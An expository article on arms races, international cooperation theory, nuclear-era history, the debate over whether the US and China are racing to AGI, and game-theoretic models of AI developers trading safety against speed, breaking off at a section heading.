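# Arms races and international joint development of a transformative technology

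## What are an arms race and a joint project?

When two rival states are both close to a powerful new technology, each can hurry to get it first, or at least not last. Or it can make an arrangement with the other, anything from exchanging facts to sharing a single laboratory that both pay for and govern. Hurrying is expensive and may be dangerous, while an arrangement leaves each side exposed if the other breaks it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice over nuclear weapons. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine how competition, above all between the United States and China, might play out over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.

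### Arms races and technology races

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military capability quickly, each largely in response to the other. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* reserves the term for parties who might go to war and who buy weapons to match or overcome each other's. Fierce competition between microchip makers is an arms race only figuratively, because nobody expects it to end in war. A familiar real example is the American nuclear build-up, which went from about 1,000 warheads in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967.

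In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a threshold for how quickly military spending must grow to count as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies it to AI. Military spending historically grows by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent on both sides, and sometimes by 20 or 25. Modernising a state's forces, even with a particular rival in mind, is not enough to count as an arms race. By this test, military AI was not an arms race either. One estimate for fiscal year 2020 put American defence research on AI at $5 billion, roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

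That figure is old, and the test misses private spending. Even then, private companies did most of the spending on AI, and little of their money went into weapons. Defence budgets are therefore a poor measure of competition over a dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A wider term is "technology race", a competition to be first to a capability, whether or not it is a weapon. Two states can be in a technology race without being in an arms race. An arms race can also involve no new technology, if both states only build more of the weapons they already have.

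Some writers think even the term "technology race" is too strong for AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the race to the Moon had a finish line and AI has none, and that a leader's discoveries leak to its pursuers. The American company OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Their argument is a fair objection to talk of "winning", but it is weaker against the simpler claim that each side hurries because it fears the other, since a side can fear being second even if there is no finish line.

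A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power or the economy as much as nuclear weapons or industrialisation did. Scharre's figures illustrate how large the change from industrialisation was. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface. A government that expects another change this large will be reluctant to let another country develop the technology first.

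### Forms of cooperation

W. W. Norton's *Interactions*, a textbook chapter on international politics, defines cooperation as two or more actors adopting policies that make at least one of them better off and none worse off. Rivals close to developing a powerful technology can cooperate in four main ways, ranging from easy to very demanding.

The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging information. Each side tells the other something about what it is building, how far it has got or what has gone wrong. Each gives up some secrecy but otherwise carries on as before.

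The next arrangement is arms control, in which each party keeps its own programme but accepts limits on what it builds or does there. Two treaties set limits of this kind, and neither involved building anything jointly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to reduce their battleship fleets to fixed ratios and stop building new battleships for ten years. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I, the first treaty from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, to hold their launchers for ballistic nuclear missiles at the existing number.

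In a joint project beside national ones, several states (or companies) jointly fund and govern a project to build a technology, and they learn from one another. Each partner may also run its own programme, which the others don't control.

The most demanding form is a joint project with a monopoly, in which the parties close down or hand over any projects of their own so that only the shared one remains. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy was an example.

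Arms control and joint development are different policies, though people often treat the second as a stronger version of the first. Arms control slows or caps the rivals' programmes without merging them, and the main risk is that a partner secretly exceeds the cap. Joint development merges work without necessarily capping anything, so a partner may learn all it can and then use the knowledge at home. A joint laboratory beside two national ones may leave the race between the national ones as fast as it was, or even speed it up. Only the monopoly combines the two policies, since it consists of a joint project plus an arms control agreement with a limit of zero on everything outside the project, and it therefore has the difficulties of both.

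### Why rivals who would gain from a deal may not make one

A state can frighten its neighbours without meaning to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of how steps that one state takes for its own safety often make others less safe. In his example, Britain before the First World War needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany, which had trade and colonies to lose, built a powerful navy of its own, and the British objected that such a navy could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was an instrument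 against them, but that they often overlooked what their own ships could do to Germany.

The other difficulty, which remains even when nobody is planning an attack, is that states may care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that benefits it greatly if it believes its partners are benefiting more, because today's partner may use the extra strength against it later. *Relative gains*, a lesson from an Open University course on China and the United States, gives the example that either country might pass up trade that would make both richer, for fear of how the other would use its share. Such trade is cooperation that harms nobody under the textbook's definition, but a government worried about its rank would disagree that it is harmless.

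Grieco put the idea into a formula. If a state gains V, its partner gains W, and k measures how much the state minds the gap, then the arrangement is worth

V − k(W − V)

to that state. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tried it with a gain of 25 for the state and 60 for its partner. At k = 0.7 the deal is worth 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, and the state just accepts. At k = 1 (to extend his example) it is worth −10 and the state walks away. Lieshout used the sum to show that the formula permits deals which Grieco's own words rule out. He also made a more important objection, which is that a state has to compare the deal with what happens if there is none. A state that a common enemy is about to destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gets far more out of it.

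### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these difficulties more precisely. Suppose states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate on a technology or race for it. Each pair of numbers below gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating:

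| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by cooperating. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by cooperating. So A races whatever B does, B reasons in the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4. Jervis found similar reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that if only Russia built a railway, Britain would be much worse off, and that if both built one, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. The author concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned the possibility that neither side might. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

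Now change a single payoff. Suppose that racing against a cooperator brings 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner has to do all the work alone and then live beside a resentful neighbour. The result is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate, but only if sufficiently confident that the other will:

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
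| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome, including racing while the other cooperates, but they may still race. Let p be the chance, as A sees it, that B will cooperate. Cooperating then brings A an average of 4p, while racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Cooperation is worthwhile only when 4p is at least p + 2, which means p must be at least two thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate therefore does better on average by racing. If both states think this, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified.

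Concern about relative gains makes this worse. Applying Grieco's formula to the payoffs of the assurance game raises the confidence that A needs from two thirds to (2 + 3k)/3, which is about 87 percent at k = 0.2. Above k = 1/3, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even with the same technology, and no amount of confidence is enough because beating a cooperator is worth more than cooperating with one.

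### Enforcement and reassurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because a state that is certain its partner will keep the deal still does better by racing. The remedy has to change the payoffs, which means enforcement. Suppose a state that races while its partner keeps the deal suffers a penalty of 2. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3, which gives exactly the table of the assurance game. If the others catch cheating only some of the time, a penalty of 2 works only when they catch it more than half the time, and a penalty of 4 only when they catch it more than a quarter of the time. Enforcement makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because each state still needs its two-thirds confidence in the other.

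Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that there is no authority above states to impose the penalty and that states cannot guarantee their own promises. They can, however, threaten to stop cooperating. If the same game goes on indefinitely, a state that cheats gains 1 point once (5 instead of 4) and then loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). The threat is enough to deter cheating as long as states value each round at least a third as much as the one before it. Much arms control relies on a threat like this. The threat is weaker for a transformative technology, because the winner of one round may be so far ahead that there are no later rounds.

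In the assurance game, states need reassurance instead. Jervis suggests inspection, and breaking a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other defects. A state can also reduce what it or its rival would lose by cooperating while the other races. If cooperating against a racer had a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will cooperate would drop from two thirds to a half. American officials and scientists in effect disagreed about this payoff when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

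Some technologies may be so dangerous that racing together is the worst outcome of all. Replacing the 2s in the prisoner's dilemma with −1 turns it into the game of Chicken. In Chicken, a state that expects its rival to race does better to give way, but each state also has a motive to look reckless so that the other will yield.

Governments cannot see each other's payoffs, and two states racing in a prisoner's dilemma look much like two states racing in an assurance game. Mistaking either game for the other does harm. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a rival that is frightened must also be aggressive. The British made the opposite mistake with Hitler, whom they tried to satisfy as if his grievances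 were limited. Inspection is useful in both games, since it raises confidence in an honest partner and the odds of catching a dishonest one. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word may also see enough to help their own side attack it.

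## Does developing a technology in parallel always lead to a race?

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game both assume two states that react to each other, but a government can develop a technology alongside another without hurrying, and it can hurry when no rival is racing it. A government that hurries may be responding to its rival's real or imagined progress, or to pressure at home from armed services, companies and scientists who want the work to continue and find a foreign threat useful. Usually more than one of these causes is present, and officials in the middle of a race have trouble telling which. Afterwards, the causes can be roughly separated by looking at how the government responded to reassuring news about its rival. A government mainly worried about the rival should have slowed down, so one that carried on and found a new reason was probably driven by something else.

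### The atomic bomb without a German rival

During the Second World War, the United States and Germany both worked on nuclear fission, but only the United States raced to build a bomb. It began the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme, largely out of fear of Germany, where chemists had discovered fission in December 1938. The fear was reasonable given what anyone in America knew, since Germany had a uranium project and some of the best physicists in the world. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the project small.

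In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, correctly concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, and its scientists tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

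So fear of Germany cannot explain the last months of the project. But domestic momentum is not necessarily the whole explanation, because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Most of the scientists also did not know what Goudsmit had found. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat did learn that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he left the project at the end of 1944. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

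### The hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States now had a real rival, and its government had to decide whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb. In this weapon a fission bomb sets off nuclear fusion, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The eight members who met at the end of October all advised against a crash programme.

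Six members of the committee wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, because it was too big for any purpose except killing civilians in enormous numbers. In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The committee also argued that the existing American stock of fission bombs was enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the same report, its members recommended building more fission weapons, including some for the battlefield, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

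The supporters of a crash programme included the physicist Edward Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, Senator Brien McMahon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They doubted that a moral example would influence Stalin. They also thought a Soviet monopoly on such a weapon would be intolerable, even if the weapon was never used, because allies and enemies would draw conclusions from it. President Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted only a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

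Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, not what it was already doing. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen weapon since before his decision. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on in either case. This is strong testimony that the Soviet Union would not have reciprocated. But Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American programme, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely anyway, because it had a large stock of fission bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. Restraint may therefore have been safe for the United States even though it would not have stopped the Soviet Union, a possibility Truman's advisers spent little time on.

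### The missile gap

The clearest case of an imagined rival came at the end of the 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 of them by 1961, against 70 American ones. The official intelligence estimate of February 1960 was lower, at 140 to 200 Soviet missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. After satellite photographs began to arrive, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had deployed only about four, at its first operational base.

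The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. But the Americans who repeated it also had their own reasons. The Air Force wanted more missiles and tended to give the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower suspected there was no gap, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he could not discuss the flights in public.

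The good news of 1961 did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy's government went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the Air Force had asked for but far more than the Soviet force of that year could justify. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He blamed uncertainty about what the Soviet Union might build later. That is fair, since missiles take years to build and a government has to plan for the forces it will face when they are ready. But it also shows how hard it is to disprove an imagined threat, because a government that learns its rival is weak today can always worry about how strong it will be in five years.

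### How long leads lasted

When both sides really were competing, the leader was rarely alone for long.

| Technology | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| ICBM, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
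| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

These figures depend on what one counts. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion and was about one twenty-fifth as powerful as the American device. If that weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead was nine months instead of three years. The Soviet lead in missiles disappears if one counts by when missiles entered service, because the two countries' missiles did so within a few months of each other, around the end of 1959.

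Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, shortened the longest lead in the table by passing on details of the American fission bomb. The lead still lasted four years, but the United States did not prevent a Soviet bomb in that time, either by agreement or by force. The value of being first therefore depends on what the leader is able and willing to do before the other side catches up.

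### Do arms races lead to war?

If arms races cause wars, even a state that expects to win the race has a reason to avoid it. Michael Wallace, whose spending threshold for an arms race Scharre applied to AI, tried to measure in 1979 whether arms races lead to war. He looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. The two sides had been in an arms race in 28 of them, and 23 of those 28 (82 percent) ended in war. Only 3 of the other 71 (4 percent) did.

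Paul Diehl, another political scientist, re-examined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker link between military build-ups and war. Wallace had counted each pair of enemies separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases, which were hardly independent of one another. His index could also be high when only one side was arming. Diehl combined the disputes that belonged together, which left 86, and counted a build-up only when both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Build-ups came before 12 of the disputes, and 3 of those 12 (25 percent) ended in war. Of the other 74 disputes, 10 (14 percent) ended in war. The numbers are so small that one more war among the 12 would have raised the rate from 25 to 33 percent.

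Susan Sample returned to the dispute in a series of articles from 1997, using several measures of a build-up and controlling for other causes of war. She found that build-ups made war more likely between major powers before 1945, but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but major powers have fought too few wars with each other since 1945 for anyone to be very sure.

These findings don't establish that arms races cause wars. States arm when they expect a war, and the statistics would look much the same if that expectation caused both the arming and the war. All three studies also start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding one. And they measure military spending, which can lag behind fear, as it did when fear of the missile gap peaked before many of the missiles had been built. Wallace's original figures are too unreliable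 to support the claim that an AI race would probably end in war, but Sample's result for the years before 1945 should worry anyone who thinks that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

### The American and Chinese plans for AI

The American government says it is racing. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Arbel and Tokson quote its opening sentence, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

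Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing more exactly in *Against racing to AGI*. A country races to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are mainly meant to get it there first. It will then avoid anything that slows its own developers, such as safety rules, and try to slow its competitors. In their account, the case for racing depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a large enough advantage to dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is already racing or likely to start. The dispute over China is about the last assumption.

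China published its own action plan the same month, which Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke describe it as a call for "global solidarity" on safe and fair AI and for common technical standards. The plan sounds much more cooperative than the American one, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the American document is a strategy for domestic industry and the Chinese one is a proposal about international governance, a subject on which governments tend to sound cooperative.

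A better comparison is with China's domestic plans. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious language for a national priority.

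### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ, partly because they measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months, meaning that the best Chinese models now score about as well as the best American ones did six and a half months ago. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a similar estimate of six to seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI, and suggests the gap could widen to nine. On a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47.

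Yet in October 2026 Bloomberg's research arm reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was at a record low. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for the best American model. The gap was 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. However, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. A percentage gap also depends heavily on the test, since a test on which all good models score about 80 will make them look alike. Months are a better unit for comparing leads, although estimates in months are still only as good as the tests they are based on.

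Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had the third-best model in the world in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and by mid-September the same model was ninth. In any case, a lead of six or seven months is short by historical standards. It is longer than the Soviet lead in satellites but much shorter than the other leads in the table.

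The Chinese effort is therefore real and close behind. But a short American lead does not show that both sides are racing, because a follower can also keep up by copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite a claim by the American company Anthropic that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If these accusations are right, China's progress depends partly on American models. An estimate in 80,000 Hours also puts American computing power for AI at about 16 times China's. Such a large gap would be odd if China were putting everything it had into catching up and had the chips to do it.

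In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks that American fears no longer match these measurements. Several people told her on a recent trip to Washington that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. People also cite Chinese strengths that matter less than they seem to. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Chinese researchers in America are also not leaving in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. This resembles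 the missile gap, except that the Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental missiles in 1961, while the Chinese models are good and anyone can use them.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls that went with nuclear weapons, and that China is not acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the American government has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a race to superintelligence.

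Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the race to AGI is among American companies. Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI by those companies' methods would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring it together. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI, and several prominent ones think it will need a body to act on the physical world.

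Those who think the race is real can reply that a country short of chips would behave much like this even if it badly wanted AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less money. That explains their behaviour, but it also means they could change course if chips became plentiful. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. In November 2026 the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Chinese developers were openly discussing AI that improves itself, and that one of them, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression was that Chinese companies had come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

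The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and threaten human survival. A government that believes this has a reason to be careful, but it could also conclude that it must not let a rival develop such AI alone.

Perry World House and RAND expect competition to intensify whatever its present state, and one of their contributors, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can lead to war even when those beliefs are wrong. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a position in between, that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress". Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted in Transformer, names these as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. This position fits the public record best. China is competing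 hard in AI, but there is little evidence so far that its government is in a race to superintelligence, and American officials often treat proof of competition as proof of such a race.

### Who gains from the story of a race?

Domestic pressure is easier to document than Chinese intentions. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a campaign with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against a California bill that would have required safety testing.

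Companies that sell to the military made it too. The Department of Defense's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 percent a year. This is far above Wallace's 10 percent threshold, although his threshold applies to all military spending and to both sides.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile estimates are a good example. But a claim that benefits the people making it can still be true, and many people who believe in the race have no contract to win. It is more telling that companies cite the same threat to support opposite policies, which means the threat is probably not what decides between them. Anthropic has used competition with China to argue for tighter controls on selling chips, while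 the chipmaker Nvidia has used it to argue that America wins by selling them.

### What evidence would settle it?

Much of the evidence that China was racing would be visible from outside. If the Chinese government wanted superintelligence first, it would probably gather scattered computing power into a few very large projects. China's best developers, most of whom now let anyone download their models, would stop publishing them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes monitoring the electricity that Chinese data centres use, the amount of chip smuggling, and the most important companies and researchers. If China's supply of advanced chips increased, how it used them would be the most informative evidence. Using them mainly to run AI for ordinary businesses would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, while using them for a few enormous training runs under state direction would support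 the view that only scarcity has held China back.

The missile gap suggests a simple test for the United States, which is whether the government relaxes when the country's lead grows. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that it would not. American companies need a different test because they also compete with each other. If they speed up after a release by an American competitor but hardly react to a Chinese one, China is not driving them, even if they tell Congress it is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, wrote that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China. If American companies did not slow down even by that much, the more likely reason would be their rivalry with one another.

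All such evidence goes out of date, because describing a race can help to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account takes hold, and Arbel and Tokson expect each country to see the other's investment as a threat, as in a security dilemma. There is already some sign of this. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

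## When do competing developers cut safety, and when do they slow down together?

A developer can save time by testing less, or by releasing a system before anyone understands it well. If the technology is dangerous enough, this endangers rivals and the public as well as the developer. Researchers have built several mathematical models in which developers trade safety against speed. These models help to show when a developer gains from cutting safety, though they are simple and can't predict what a particular company will do. Two of them have opposite implications for whether rivals should know about each other's progress.

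### A race in which everyone chooses once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

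A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Its payoff from winning equals its own safety level, so it would get just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

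(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by dropping its safety level just below 0.2, but it would then get slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by losing. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader therefore avoids 0.6 because the second team would overtake it, even though with no rivals it would choose complete safety.

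### More teams, more enmity and more information

A leader's safety depends on its lead, and leads vary. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
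|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, because they shrink the top team's lead over the second. That lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

More surprisingly, information adds risk. Two teams that know nothing about their positions choose complete safety here, because a small cut would probably not change who wins. Once they learn that they are almost level, a small cut would decide the race, so each has a reason to choose less safety than the other. Learning that they are far apart can't offset this, because their safety was already at its maximum of 1.

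However, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or working on joint projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that companies could also make losing less painful by promising in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each company in the example above pledges half of its winnings to causes that all of them value at 80 percent of keeping the money. The leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both companies also gain from the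 promise, as the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 and the second company's from 0.2 to about 0.47. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company powerful enough to make such profits may also be powerful enough to break its promise.

### When firms can respond to each other

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses only once, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's technology is more advanced than safety research can handle. Once either firm passes that limit, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

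Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β, with α greater than β. Suppose the two firms start with equal capability, at the safety boundary. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms instead move at speed g and stay on the boundary. Their profits then grow at only g(α − β), but neither firm runs any risk.

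Racing exposes the firms to a hazard, λ, the rate at which disasters arrive. A constant hazard reduces the expected value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. If r is the discount rate, then for each unit of current profit

pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings. So firms that care only about profit prefer joint restraint when the hazard is at least as large as the growth they would give up. If the danger rises as the firms move further past the boundary, λ is what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

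For example, if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the threshold is 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing about 0.345, so both firms would be better off pacing. At a hazard of 0.2, racing is worth about 0.455, so both would rather race.

This is a high threshold from the public's point of view. If the unit of time were a year, a hazard of 0.5 would mean a 39 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. The numbers are illustrative, but in general, the faster profits grow, the more danger a profit-maximising firm will accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

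### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

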